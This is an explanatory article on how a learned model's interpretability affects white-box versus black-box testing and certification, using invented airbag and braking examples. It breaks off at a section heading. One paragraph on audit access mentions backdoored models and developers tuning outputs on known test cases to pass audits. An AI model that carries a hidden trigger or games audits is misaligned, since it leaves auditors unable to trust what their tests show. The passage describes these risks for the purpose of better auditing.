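# How the interpretability of a learned model affects whether it can be tested as a white box or a black box

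## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

In white-box testing, also called structural testing, software testers choose or judge their tests by the internal structure of the component. In black-box testing, they use only its inputs, outputs and requirements. Engineers who build machine learning into safety-relevant products have long held that the kind of model determines which of the two they can use. Wachenfeld and Winner summarized this view in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Learn?*, a 2016 book chapter on automated driving. They wrote that learned decision trees "of limited extent" and manageable sets of learned rules are easy to interpret and therefore permit white-box tests, while random forests and neural networks are hard for testers to interpret and so amount to a black box.

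The claim covers only small trees and small rule sets. Wachenfeld and Winner do not say how many questions or rules make a model unmanageable, so the boundary is a matter of judgement. The claim also covers only models that no longer change after training. They have in mind a model that a manufacturer trains during development, tests, approves and ships unchanged. They argue that the known methods of verification and validation stay valid for such a model, whereas one that kept learning on the road would drift away from the version the testers examined.

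The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) makes the same distinction. It calls a fixed system "locked" and rates it far easier to test than an adaptive one, because a locked system's expected results do not change. A retrained model counts as a new system and needs to be tested again. Even a locked model can give slightly different outputs for the same input if it is a large neural network, because of rounding and parallel hardware.

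### How the four kinds of model produce an output

A trained model is a function whose details come from data rather than a programmer. The developer picks a general form, such as a decision tree, and collects example inputs with their correct outputs. A training algorithm then adjusts the details until the model's outputs match the correct ones well enough.

Airbags make a good example, because the engineers behind the claim worked on them. Wachenfeld and Winner describe a data set of 40 representative crashes. Each crash comes with 30 values, among them readings of acceleration, pressure and impact sound at various points of the car, and with a label for whether the airbag should have fired. The trained model then has to decide about crashes that are not among the forty. (The thresholds in the following examples are invented.)

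A decision tree runs a sequence of checks on its input. The result of each check leads to another check or to a leaf, which holds the output. For example, a small airbag tree might first check whether the deceleration exceeds 30 g. If not, the airbag stays shut. Otherwise, the tree checks the pressure at the bumper and fires the airbag only if that pressure exceeds a limit.

A rule set is a collection of if-then rules that together give the output. The tree can be rewritten as the rule "If deceleration is above 30 g and bumper pressure is above the limit, fire; otherwise do not."

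A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data, and combines their outputs by averaging or voting. If a forest has three trees and two of them output "fire", the airbag fires. Forests used in practice often have hundreds of trees.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed formula to the sum. A common formula is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a unit has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of zero, inputs of 4 and 1 give a sum of 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1, so the unit outputs 1. Inputs of 4 and 3 give a sum of −1, so it outputs 0.

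This arithmetic is easy to follow, but there is a lot of it, and the individual numbers mean little. ALVINN, an early network that steered a vehicle from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, had 960 inputs, 4 units in the middle and 30 outputs. That makes 3,960 weights if every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, and an engineer could not simply check one of those weights against a requirement, as one can with "above 30 g". Present-day deep-learning models can contain billions of parameters, as ISTQB notes.

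### Test cases, oracles and coverage

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues work from a definition of testing as doing something to a system and observing the response. A test case pairs an input with the result the tester expects. The test oracle is whatever tells the tester which output is correct. Barr and colleagues define it formally as a partial function from sequences of stimuli and responses to true or false. "Partial" means that the function is undefined for some sequences.

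The oracle is trivial for a program that squares numbers, since input *i* must give output *i*². An airbag is harder to test because somebody has to decide whether a particular crash warranted firing it. When specifications and automated checks can't determine whether an output is correct, a person has to judge it. According to ISTQB, machine learning makes this harder because the requirements often start as vague goals and reach the model only implicitly, through the training data.

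The structure of a model can therefore help a tester find cases worth checking, but it does not supply the correct output for them. The airbag tree has three leaves: one for a mild deceleration, one for a strong deceleration with low bumper pressure, and one for a strong deceleration with high bumper pressure, where the airbag fires. A white-box tester would pick at least one crash for each leaf. Structural coverage is the share of such internal elements that a set of tests has exercised. If two tests reach only the mild leaf and the firing leaf, they cover two leaves out of three, or 67%, and the tester can see that no test has tried a strong deceleration with low bumper pressure. A crash expert would have to decide whether the airbag should stay shut in that case.

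A black-box tester starts from the requirements. For instance, an airbag must trigger within 15 to 30 milliseconds in a front crash, according to *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements* (Nusser, Otte and colleagues, 2009). The tester would feed the component recorded and simulated crashes, many of them near the severity at which the airbag should begin to fire, and compare the results with the requirement. This works for any component, whether or not it is interpretable.

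Black-box testing is limited by the number of possible inputs. Thirty measured values with only ten settings each give 10³⁰ combinations, and a rig that ran a billion tests a second would need more than 30 trillion years to try them all. Testers can therefore only try a sample of the inputs, and they have to infer from it how the model behaves on the rest.

### What certification asks for

Certification is a formal finding by an authority or assessor that a component meets its safety requirements. The developer generally has to write down the requirements, trace each one into the implementation, and show through tests and other evidence that the finished component meets them under its operating conditions.

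Models trained from data fit this pattern badly. The established framework in aviation relies on requirements-driven development, which Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, judges unsuitable for systems whose development is driven by data. Hallerbach (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers of AI-based systems for complex real-world settings often end up with an incomplete description of the operating conditions, while many domains require a complete one for certification. ISTQB also considers it essential to understand how and why a safety-related system reaches its decisions. The research institute Fraunhofer IKS finds that machinery standards mostly apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software and offer little guidance on which models to use.

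A small decision tree appeals to engineers in this position because they can compare its conditions with the requirements line by line, much as they would with handwritten code.

### Where the claim comes from

Wachenfeld and Winner support the claim with two references and report no experiment. Both references appear in the literature list of the German edition, *Autonomes Fahren* (2015), edited by Maurer, Gerdes, Lenz and Winner. They cite Clemens Otte's 2013 review of safe and interpretable machine learning for the ease of interpreting trees and rules, and Burgdorf's 2010 book on assuring product families in the car industry for white-box test procedures. The step from "easy to interpret" to "open to white-box testing" needs checking more than any other part of the claim, even though it looks natural.

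Otte's concern with interpretability goes back to work at Siemens and the University of Magdeburg. In *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*, Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann (2008) consider tasks in which nobody can correct a wrong decision, such as deploying an airbag, which can fire only once. They argue that training data in practical applications are often too sparse, and the inputs too many, for a statistical estimate of the risk to be good enough. Most problems call for models with many inputs, and such models are hard to verify, may fit accidents of the training data, and often behave in unclear ways between and beyond the known examples. Otte's 2013 review made this a general demand that the engineer must ensure the model is correct for all possible combinations of inputs, not only for the available data.

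Extrapolation is a model's behaviour beyond the known examples. Nusser and colleagues illustrate its danger with a support vector machine, a model that sorts inputs into two classes by comparing them with selected training examples. They trained it on a problem with two inputs. It performed acceptably on the data, but its decision changed arbitrarily from one class to the other in a region with no data.

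The formula of such a model shows how this can happen. With the Gaussian kernel that they used, the model computes

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

and the sign of f(x) gives the class. Here the xᵢ are the selected training examples, yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to their class, and the αᵢ are positive weights set by training. The constant γ fixes how quickly an example's influence fades with distance, and b is an offset. Close to the data, the nearest examples dominate the sum. Further out every exponential term shrinks towards zero, and the sign comes to depend on small remainders and on b, a number that training chose in order to fit points somewhere else. The class can then flip in a place where no example supports a flip.

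A high score on test data doesn't rule out this fault, because test data from the same source as the training data will usually have the same gap. With two inputs, an engineer can plot the model's decision over the whole plane and see the fault, but Nusser and colleagues point out that this is infeasible with many inputs.

Instead, they wanted a model with "well-defined" behaviour, meaning that one can determine its decision exactly for every point of the input space. Taken literally, this is a weak demand, because any fixed and repeatable model, including a neural network, can be run at the point in question. Their stronger aim was for an expert to survey the model's behaviour over the entire space and approve it. They achieved this by combining submodels with only two or three inputs each, small enough to plot, and they report that the approach went into use in automotive safety electronics.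 Nusser's Magdeburg dissertation, *Robust learning in safety-related domains* (2009), treats the same class of problems.

Decision trees also have the extrapolation problem. The leaf for "deceleration above 30 g, bumper pressure above the limit" covers a deceleration of 300 g even if the training data held no such crash, and the output there may be as baseless as the support vector machine's. The advantage of a small tree is that its reader can see which inputs the leaf covers and ask whether it should cover them. If that is right, the case for readable models is that they make faults easier to find, which helps only if somebody reads them.

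The view is still held, though not always for the same reason. THI's *Validation by Design*, a research project in Ingolstadt with funding from Audi, describes deep neural networks and ensemble methods as black boxes that are hard to validate under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. THI says a common response is to use only shallow models. But it calls the deep networks and ensembles black boxes because they are based on training data and not on physical rules. By that reasoning, a learned decision tree with three leaves would also be a black box. Wachenfeld and Winner's version is more useful to examine because it depends on whether a tester can understand the model.

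### What would count for and against it

For small trees and rule sets, the claim gains support if people read these models correctly and if tests chosen from a model's structure find faults that tests chosen from the requirements miss. It loses support if trees accurate enough for real tasks are too large for anyone to read.

For forests and networks, the strongest evidence against the claim would be software that uses a model's internals without anyone understanding them, either to pick tests that expose faults or to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Showing that a tester can inspect the weights would not be enough, because "white box" can refer to access, understanding or computation, and the claim is about understanding. A coverage figure for a network would not be enough either, unless sets of tests with higher coverage also find more faults. If such methods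 work on toy networks but keep failing on networks as large as those engineers put into vehicles, the claim still holds in practice, whether or not it holds in principle.

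## What does a tester need from the inside of a model: access, understanding or computation?

Whether a random forest is a white box or a black box depends on how the writer defines the terms. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, call a model a white box if people can follow its logic, as they can with decision trees, rules and logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability). Random forests and neural networks are black boxes under that definition. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, call every machine-learning model a white box, because its developer can look up every internal number.

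These writers mean different things by the term. A tester may have access to a model's internals, understand them, or have software that can compute with them, and each permits a different kind of work. Understanding and computation both require access, but a tester can have access without either.

### What each one lets a tester do

A tester needs only access to a model's internals to measure structural coverage. Software can record which leaves of a decision tree the tests reached, or which units of a neural network gave an output above zero, without anyone knowing what those leaves or units represent.

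Access also lets software search for revealing test cases using the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input. Take the ReLU unit from the earlier example, with weights 0.5 and −1, and suppose an airbag fires whenever the unit's output is above zero, as it is for inputs of 4 and 1. The gradient there is (0.5, −1). To find a similar crash in which the airbag does not fire, the software moves the inputs against the gradient, lowering the first and raising the second by twice as much. At 3.6 and 1.8 the weighted sum reaches zero and the decision changes. A crash expert can then judge whether it should change there. For a full network, the software repeatedly calculates the gradient and moves the inputs a small step.

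A tester without access to the weights can estimate the gradient by changing each input slightly in turn and measuring the change in output. With 30 measured values, this takes 31 runs for every step, whereas software that has the weights gets all 30 rates of change from one forward and one backward pass. Where the output is flat, the gradient gives no direction to move in. For inputs of 4 and 3, for example, the unit's sum is negative and its output is a flat zero. A decision tree's output is flat everywhere except at the thresholds, so gradient search is useless and testers have to work from the thresholds themselves.

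People who understand a model can review it through inspections and walkthroughs. In an inspection, reviewers read the component and compare it with its requirements. In a walkthrough, its developer leads colleagues through it, often with sample inputs. Unlike coverage software, reviewers can use their own knowledge of the subject to object to a rule, even if nobody has written down the correct one.

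Computation lets a tester prove how a model behaves across a range of inputs, including ones nobody has tried. Suppose that in every mild crash the first input of the ReLU unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. The sum is then at most 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 1 = −0.5, so the airbag stays shut in all mild crashes. Somebody still has to decide which inputs count as mild and what the airbag should do, but the proof doesn't require interpreting the weights.

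### Are machine-learning models "in fact white boxes"?

Winter and colleagues, who work at the certification company TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University Linz, argue that models are white boxes because developers can trace every calculation in a network down to the last bit. If a model were a true black box, an assessor could be sure of its behaviour only after trying every possible input, which is infeasible, so certification would be impossible.

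In one of their examples of what access adds, an assessor who knows a model's formula may know that its output changes smoothly, or at least without jumps. For the unit with weights 0.5 and −1, changing each input by no more than 0.1 changes the output by no more than 0.15, so a single test limits what the output can be for all inputs in that range. An assessor who sees only inputs and outputs can't exclude a jump between two tested points.

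They concede that the number of operations makes it very difficult or even impossible for a person to understand the process as a whole, and they deliberately exclude interpretability from their definition of a white box. Their certification procedure also relies on the internals less than one would expect from their argument. It requires correctly implemented training algorithms and models that meet minimum performance requirements in a statistically significant way, and black-box tests can establish the performance. The procedure covers only low-risk applications, so it offers little guidance for high-risk ones such as airbags.

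In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) take the opposing view that non-interpretability is an obstacle to safety assurance because it prevents manual white-box methods such as inspections and walkthroughs. They add that it hampers formal verification and static analysis (automated examination of software without running it), since someone has to understand the implementation to interpret the results. Their example is a model that recognizes pedestrians. No one can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but everyone is an expert on the subject, so a reviewer who could follow the model's reasoning would notice bad logic.

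These positions are compatible, because Winter and colleagues are talking about access and Salay and Czarnecki about understanding. The more useful part of the Waterloo report estimates how many verification and testing methods are lost when a component can't be understood. Salay and Czarnecki judged which of the methods recommended in ISO 26262 would still apply to an unreadable component, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. If the component had a specification, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remained, compared with 50% and 52% for a readable component without a specification.

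On this estimate, an unreadable model rules out most of the reviewing but hardly any of the testing, and a missing specification restricts testing far more than unreadable internals do. This is a problem for Wachenfeld and Winner's claim, which is about tests. But the estimate covers only whether a method can be applied, and a coverage measurement can be possible on a network and still find no faults.

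### How much access an outside assessor needs

A manufacturer that trains its own airbag model has full access to it. An outside assessor, or a carmaker that buys the component from a supplier, may have much less. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for AI systems in general, particularly large commercial models whose developers keep the details private.

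Auditors can have several levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only choose inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the outputs of individual units), the gradients and the ability to train the model further. There is also "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. None of these levels requires the auditor to understand the model.

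Their first argument against relying on black-box access is that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, which are faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. If a product combines a model with a filter that blocks some outputs, a black-box auditor can't examine the model separately. Auditors with access to gradients can search for failures more efficiently, and if they can train the model further, they can look for harmful capabilities that don't appear in ordinary use.

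Casper and colleagues draw these points from existing research and did not run their own experiment comparing how well auditors with different levels of access find the same planted faults. Much of the evidence concerns generative models, which accept almost any text or image. A component that takes 30 sensor readings has a smaller range of possible inputs, but still far too many combinations to try them all.

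A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. It gives the practical reasons that auditors can query a system as often as they like, the same procedure works for any kind of model, the developer discloses little, and the results reflect how the system behaves. The paper does not say when auditors need more access. Its argument is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, because a tester who has read every weight of a network still has to run it, and they never suggest otherwise.

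### How hard it is to compute an answer

Even with access to every weight in a model, software may need longer than anyone can wait to answer a question about it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard it is to compute the answers to four such questions for three classes of model. The analysis covers models whose inputs and output are all yes-or-no values.

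The decision diagrams in the analysis generalize decision trees by allowing branches to merge again. The linear models compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. The networks have several layers of ReLU units.

| Question about the model | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum change:** can changing at most *k* inputs change the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
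| **Checking a sufficient reason:** do these input values fix the output, whatever the other inputs are? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| **Smallest sufficient reason:** are *k* or fewer of the input values enough to fix the output? | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| **Counting:** with some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give "yes"? | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

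"Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, the time grows much faster in the worst case, whatever the method. A proposed solution to an NP-complete question is quick to check but may be slow to find. For a coNP-complete question, a counterexample is quick to check, but showing that none exists may be slow. Theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions would stay hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly, and that the hardest problems in #P, a class of counting problems, are harder still.

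Checking a sufficient reason, which means checking whether certain input values guarantee an output, is the closest to checking a safety requirement. To check that an airbag never fires in a mild crash, a tester fixes the crash severity at "mild" and checks whether the output stays "do not fire" for every combination of the other inputs. For a decision tree, software deletes the branches that contradict "mild" and checks the remaining leaves. The requirement is proved if they are all labelled "do not fire".

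The minimum change is also easy to find in a tree by working up from the leaves. The small airbag tree has yes-or-no checks for strong deceleration and then for high bumper pressure. For a mild crash with low pressure, the software gives the "fire" leaf the value 0, because reaching it changes the output, and gives the other leaves infinity. Each step up adds 1 if the branch contradicts the actual input. The pressure check gets the value 1 and the deceleration check gets 2, so two inputs must change for the airbag to fire.

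Such shortcuts are hard to find for networks because a network can imitate any logical formula. If its inputs are each 0 or 1, a ReLU unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a logical "and". Other units can act as "or" and "not". Asking whether a network ever outputs "yes" can therefore amount to asking whether a complicated formula can ever be true, which is a standard example of a hard problem.

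So far the table agrees with the engineers' ranking, since networks are never easier than trees and usually harder. In other places it departs from what one would expect:

- Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for plain decision trees. The path to a leaf is itself a sufficient reason, but some of its checks may be superfluous, and it can be hard to find the shortest version.
- Exact counting is as hard for linear models as for networks, although many people regard linear models as the most readable of all. The difference returns if an estimate will do, because software can approximate the count efficiently for linear models, but not for networks.
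- Depth is not the main source of difficulty. All the hardness results for networks already hold with a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues needed a finer measure, and a restriction on the size of the weights, to show that networks with 6 layers are easier to question than networks with 36.

Size matters most for the dispute about white boxes. A tree with a million leaves counts as easy in this analysis because software can go through them in moments, but no reviewer will read them all. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs belongs to a hard class, yet a computer can try all 1,024 combinations. Ease of computation therefore doesn't imply ease of reading, or vice versa. Barceló and colleagues call their measure a formal proxy and don't claim that it is the right definition of interpretability. They note that it describes the worst case and that the ranking depends on the questions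 chosen. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to ensembles of models.

### What it takes to understand a model

In *ML interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Tim Räz also finds that trees and linear models don't fit on a single scale. He asks what people grasp when they understand the function that a model computes. In a linear model, each input contributes separately, and the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so readers who know how the model behaves at one point know how it behaves at all points. Readers can't infer a tree's behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another, so they have to survey how the tree divides up the inputs and then look at each part.

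A few well-chosen checks can determine a linear model, whereas a tester who has examined half the leaves of a tree knows nothing about the other half. A tree is therefore readable only if a reader can take in all of it. Räz counts only small trees as interpretable for a related reason. A tree that can grow without limit can reproduce any finite data set perfectly, however irregular. He gives no maximum size and treats interpretability as a matter of degree.

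That degree depends on the number of inputs, the size of the model, how nonlinear each input's effect is, and how strongly inputs interact. Deep networks do badly on all four. A model that does badly on one can make up for it on the others. The small airbag tree, for example, has an interaction, since the bumper pressure matters only if the deceleration is strong, but it is still perfectly clear.

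Räz builds on the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who argued in 2018 that interpretability is not one concept. Lipton distinguishes being able to run a model by hand from being able to say what each of its parts means. He also notes that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to compete with more complex models in accuracy. If an input is an obscure combination of sensor readings, its weight is hard to interpret even though the number is easy to read.

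For safety work, Ward's *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, recommends deciding in advance who needs to understand the system, what they need to understand and when. For example, an investigator may want to know why an airbag failed to fire in one crash, while a tester wants to know whether it could fail in any crash.

### Do people who can read a model find its faults?

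Experiments support part of the engineers' ranking. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people recruited online to work out a model's output by hand, and then to say what it would be if one input changed slightly. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The models had two to five inputs, and guessing would get half the answers right. Among the 930 people whose answers counted, 77% worked out the tree's output correctly, 64% the regression's and 60% the network's. When an input changed, 77% were again correct for the tree, but 54% were correct for the network, which was statistically no better than guessing.

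People can follow the arithmetic of a tiny network if someone lays it out for them, but this doesn't give them a sense of how the network behaves. Some needed more than half an hour. For trees, people's accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, which is consistent with the restriction to small trees. For rules, however, Slack and colleagues cite six earlier studies, with 900 participants in total, in which more complicated rule sets slowed people down without significantly reducing their accuracy.

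A model's layout also affects how well people understand it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in a weighted sum. Participants answered questions about the tables more accurately, quickly and confidently than questions about the other forms. A tree can be rewritten as a table that lists each combination of conditions with its result, so a reviewer who struggles with a tree may do better with the same model as a table.

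All of these tasks test whether people can use a model, but a tester needs to notice when a model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments on this with 3,800 laypeople. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

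The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. But people who could see coefficients corrected the price of the one-bedroom apartment less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

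In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own price for every apartment before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that people who could predict the model's price had then stayed close to it. They tested the distraction idea on another 800 people. Those who saw the coefficients again did worse without a warning, but the groups did not differ significantly when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

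These results are evidence against the assumption that people will notice a model's faults if they can see how it works. They are weaker evidence against white-box testing, because the participants were laypeople pricing an apartment with a linear model. Safety engineers looking for faults in a decision tree might do better. The researchers themselves read the model's coefficients, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment as a test case, which exposed the fault. They remark that this analysis would have been harder with a black box.

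## How are learned decision trees and rule sets tested from the inside?

Suppose an automatic braking component in a car receives two numbers: the gap *x* to the vehicle ahead, from 5 to 100 metres, and the closing speed *v*, from 0 to 40 metres per second. At a constant closing speed, the vehicles collide after *x*/*v* seconds. The component must brake whenever this time is below 1 second, which is when *v* is numerically greater than *x*.

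Suppose a training algorithm has produced the following tree from recorded traffic. (The example is invented, like the airbag tree.)

```
if x <= 20:
    if v <= 4:       do not brake   (near, slow)
    else:            brake          (near, fast)
else:
    if v <= 18:      do not brake   (far, slow)
    else:
        if x <= 30:  brake          (middle, fast)
        else:        do not brake   (far, fast)
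```

The tree has four checks and five leaves, so it is easy to read, but it contains a dangerous fault. The car does not brake when the gap is 32 metres and the closing speed is 40 m/s, although a collision is only 0.8 seconds away.

### Checking every leaf against the requirement

The most thorough way to find this fault is to check the leaves one by one. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model* (2019) formally defines a tree as nodes joined by edges. Functions assign a check to each decision node, a result of that check to each edge, and an output to each leaf. Software finds which inputs reach a leaf by following the edges from the root to that leaf and collecting the conditions along the way. For the far-fast leaf, the conditions are x > 20, v > 18 and x > 30, which simplify to x > 30 and v > 18.

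With two inputs, the gap and the closing speed, every leaf is a rectangle. A leaf that brakes can't violate the requirement, so the tester only has to check the leaves that don't brake. The time to collision shrinks as the gap gets smaller and as the closing speed rises, so the most dangerous point in a leaf is the corner with the smallest gap and the highest speed. If it is acceptable not to brake at that corner, it is acceptable everywhere else in the leaf, and the tester doesn't have to try any other point.

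| Leaf | Output | Worst corner | x/v there | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, slow: x ≤ 20, v ≤ 4 | No brake | x = 5, v = 4 | 1.25 s | Met |
| Near, fast: x ≤ 20, v > 4 | Brake | None | – | Met |
| Far, slow: x > 20, v ≤ 18 | No brake | x just over 20, v = 18 | 1.11 s | Met |
| Middle, fast: 20 < x ≤ 30, v > 18 | Brake | None | – | Met |
| Far, fast: x > 30, v > 18 | No brake | x just over 30, v = 40 | 0.75 s | **Violated** |

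Only the far-fast leaf fails, on inputs with 30 < x < v ≤ 40, which form a triangle with corners at (30, 30), (30, 40) and (40, 40). The table covers every possible input and also shows a possible repair, which is to raise the threshold in the last check from 30 metres to 40. The worst corner of the far-fast leaf would then be just over 40 metres at 40 m/s, where x/v is just over 1 second.

A tree that passes this check can still behave badly in ways the requirement doesn't cover. For example, the near-fast leaf brakes at a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, when a collision is 4 seconds away. If a second requirement prohibited braking more than 3 seconds before a collision, the tester would check the opposite corner, where the gap is largest and the speed lowest. The near-fast leaf would fail there because it would brake almost 5 seconds before a collision.

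Checking only the corners also depends on the danger rising steadily with v and falling steadily with x. For other requirements, the worst point may be in the middle of a leaf, and software then has to search for it.

A program can run this check without anyone reading the tree, as long as someone has written the requirement in terms of x and v.

### Choosing test cases from the structure

Often there is no such requirement, or only an expert can judge individual cases. Testers then need a manageable number of test cases. In *Datamorphic Testing* (2018), Zhu, Liu and colleagues argue that most test techniques don't carry over to machine learning, but they make an exception for decision trees. Software engineers have long used decision trees and decision tables in ordinary programs and have well-defined techniques for testing them. Testers can adapt these techniques to learned trees to generate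 test cases and measure whether they have enough.

Written as a decision table, the brake tree looks like this:

| Gap | v ≤ 4 | 4 < v ≤ 18 | v > 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 20 | No brake | Brake | Brake |
| 20 < x ≤ 30 | No brake | No brake | Brake |
| x > 30 | No brake | No brake | No brake |

A tester would try at least one input for each of the nine cells. The fault is also easier to notice in the table, because the bottom row shows that the component never brakes beyond 30 metres, whatever the speed. An engineer who knows that closing speeds can reach 40 m/s should find that suspicious.

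**Leaf coverage** reaches 100% with these five tests, one for each leaf:

| Test (x, v) | Leaf | x/v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | Near, slow | 5 s | No brake |
| (10, 12) | Near, fast | 0.83 s | Brake |
| (25, 10) | Far, slow | 2.5 s | No brake |
| (25, 30) | Middle, fast | 0.83 s | Brake |
| (60, 30) | Far, fast | 2 s | No brake |

All five outputs are correct, so the tester sees no sign of the fault despite full coverage. The faulty triangle takes up only about 3% of the far-fast leaf, so a single test in that leaf will probably miss it.

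**MC/DC** applies to the program code that a developer generates from the tree. It requires tests showing that each condition can by itself change a decision. In the nested form above, every decision consists of one condition, so it is enough for each check to come out both true and false. The five tests do that already. A code generator might instead write the whole tree as one formula:

brake = (x ≤ 20 and v > 4) or (x ≤ 30 and v > 18)

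This decision has four conditions, and the tester needs a pair of tests for each. For x ≤ 30, the tests (25, 30) and (60, 30) work because the other three conditions keep the same values while the output changes from "brake" to "no brake". The same five tests include a pair for each of the remaining conditions, so they achieve full MC/DC too, but they still miss the fault. Zhu and colleagues expect this kind of testing to work for trees but not for neural networks, because the testing needs explicit conditions in the code.

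**Boundary value tests** use inputs close to the thresholds. Silveira (2024), in the master's thesis *Test Data Selection Based on Applying Mutation Testing to Decision Tree Models*, describes a version that sets values 10% above or below each threshold on the path to a leaf. For the far-fast leaf, with thresholds of 30 and 18, this gives a gap of 33 metres and a closing speed of 19.8 m/s. A collision is 1.67 seconds away, so not braking is correct and the test passes.

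The fault is at the high end of the speed range. A tester can find it by treating the limits of the inputs as boundaries too, and trying a gap just over 30 metres at the maximum speed of 40 m/s. The tester can also keep the gap just over 30 metres and vary the speed across the leaf's range of 18 to 40 m/s, where about 45% of speeds reveal the fault.

The boundaries in a learned decision tree are worth testing because they can mark places where data were missing. Common tree-growing algorithms put a threshold between neighbouring values in the data. If the recordings contain an emergency at 28 metres and the next relevant case is a harmless one at 32 metres, the threshold may end up at 30, even though nobody has recorded what should happen at 31. Zhu and colleagues doubt that boundary tests make much sense for trained models. Testers invented them because programmers often get a boundary slightly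 wrong, for example by skipping the last element of a list, and a training algorithm doesn't make that kind of mistake. But missing data can also lead to bad thresholds.

Taking all the tests from recorded data is risky because few recordings will show situations such as a car closing at 40 m/s on a vehicle 32 metres ahead. Dobslaw and Feldt (2024) criticize methods for testing the boundaries of classifiers (models that sort inputs into classes) because they don't look for boundaries further away from the training data. They compare this to testing ordinary software only near inputs that are already known.

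**Mutation testing** measures how sensitive a set of tests is to small changes in the tree. The tester makes "mutants", which are copies of the tree with a small change, and runs the tests on the original and each mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output, because the method only compares the two trees' outputs.

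In *Test Data Selection Based on Applying Mutation Testing to Decision Tree Models*, Silveira, Durelli and colleagues (2023) mutate learned trees in two ways. The first replaces the "≤" in a check with "<", ">", "≥" or "=". The second replaces a threshold with another that the tree uses for the same input, with at most two threshold changes per check. For the brake tree, this gives 16 mutants with a changed operator and 4 with a changed threshold.

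The five tests kill 16 of these 20 mutants. The other four have "<" in place of "≤" and behave differently only if an input lies exactly on a threshold. Four more tests, at (20, 10), (10, 4), (25, 18) and (30, 30), kill them. The nine tests together kill every mutant, but they don't reveal the brake tree's fault, because the tree meets its requirement on all nine.

Smaller changes to the thresholds would help. To kill a mutant that uses 31 metres instead of 30, a test needs a gap between 30 and 31 metres and a speed above 18 m/s. Such a test is close to the fault, but it reveals the fault only if the speed in m/s is also numerically greater than the gap in metres.

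*Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) describes a related technique for ordinary programs, which creates one mutant for each outcome of each branch by forcing the program to take that outcome. The brake code would have eight such mutants, and the five tests detect all of them if each test compares the output with an expected value. A test that only runs the code would count towards coverage but detect none of the mutants.

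All these measures miss the fault because it is a missing distinction between dangerous and harmless speeds at gaps of 30 to 40 metres. Structural measures can show that a test has left an existing part of the tree untouched, but not that a part is missing. The leaf-by-leaf check found the fault because it compared the tree with the requirement.

### Experiments with leaf, boundary and mutation tests

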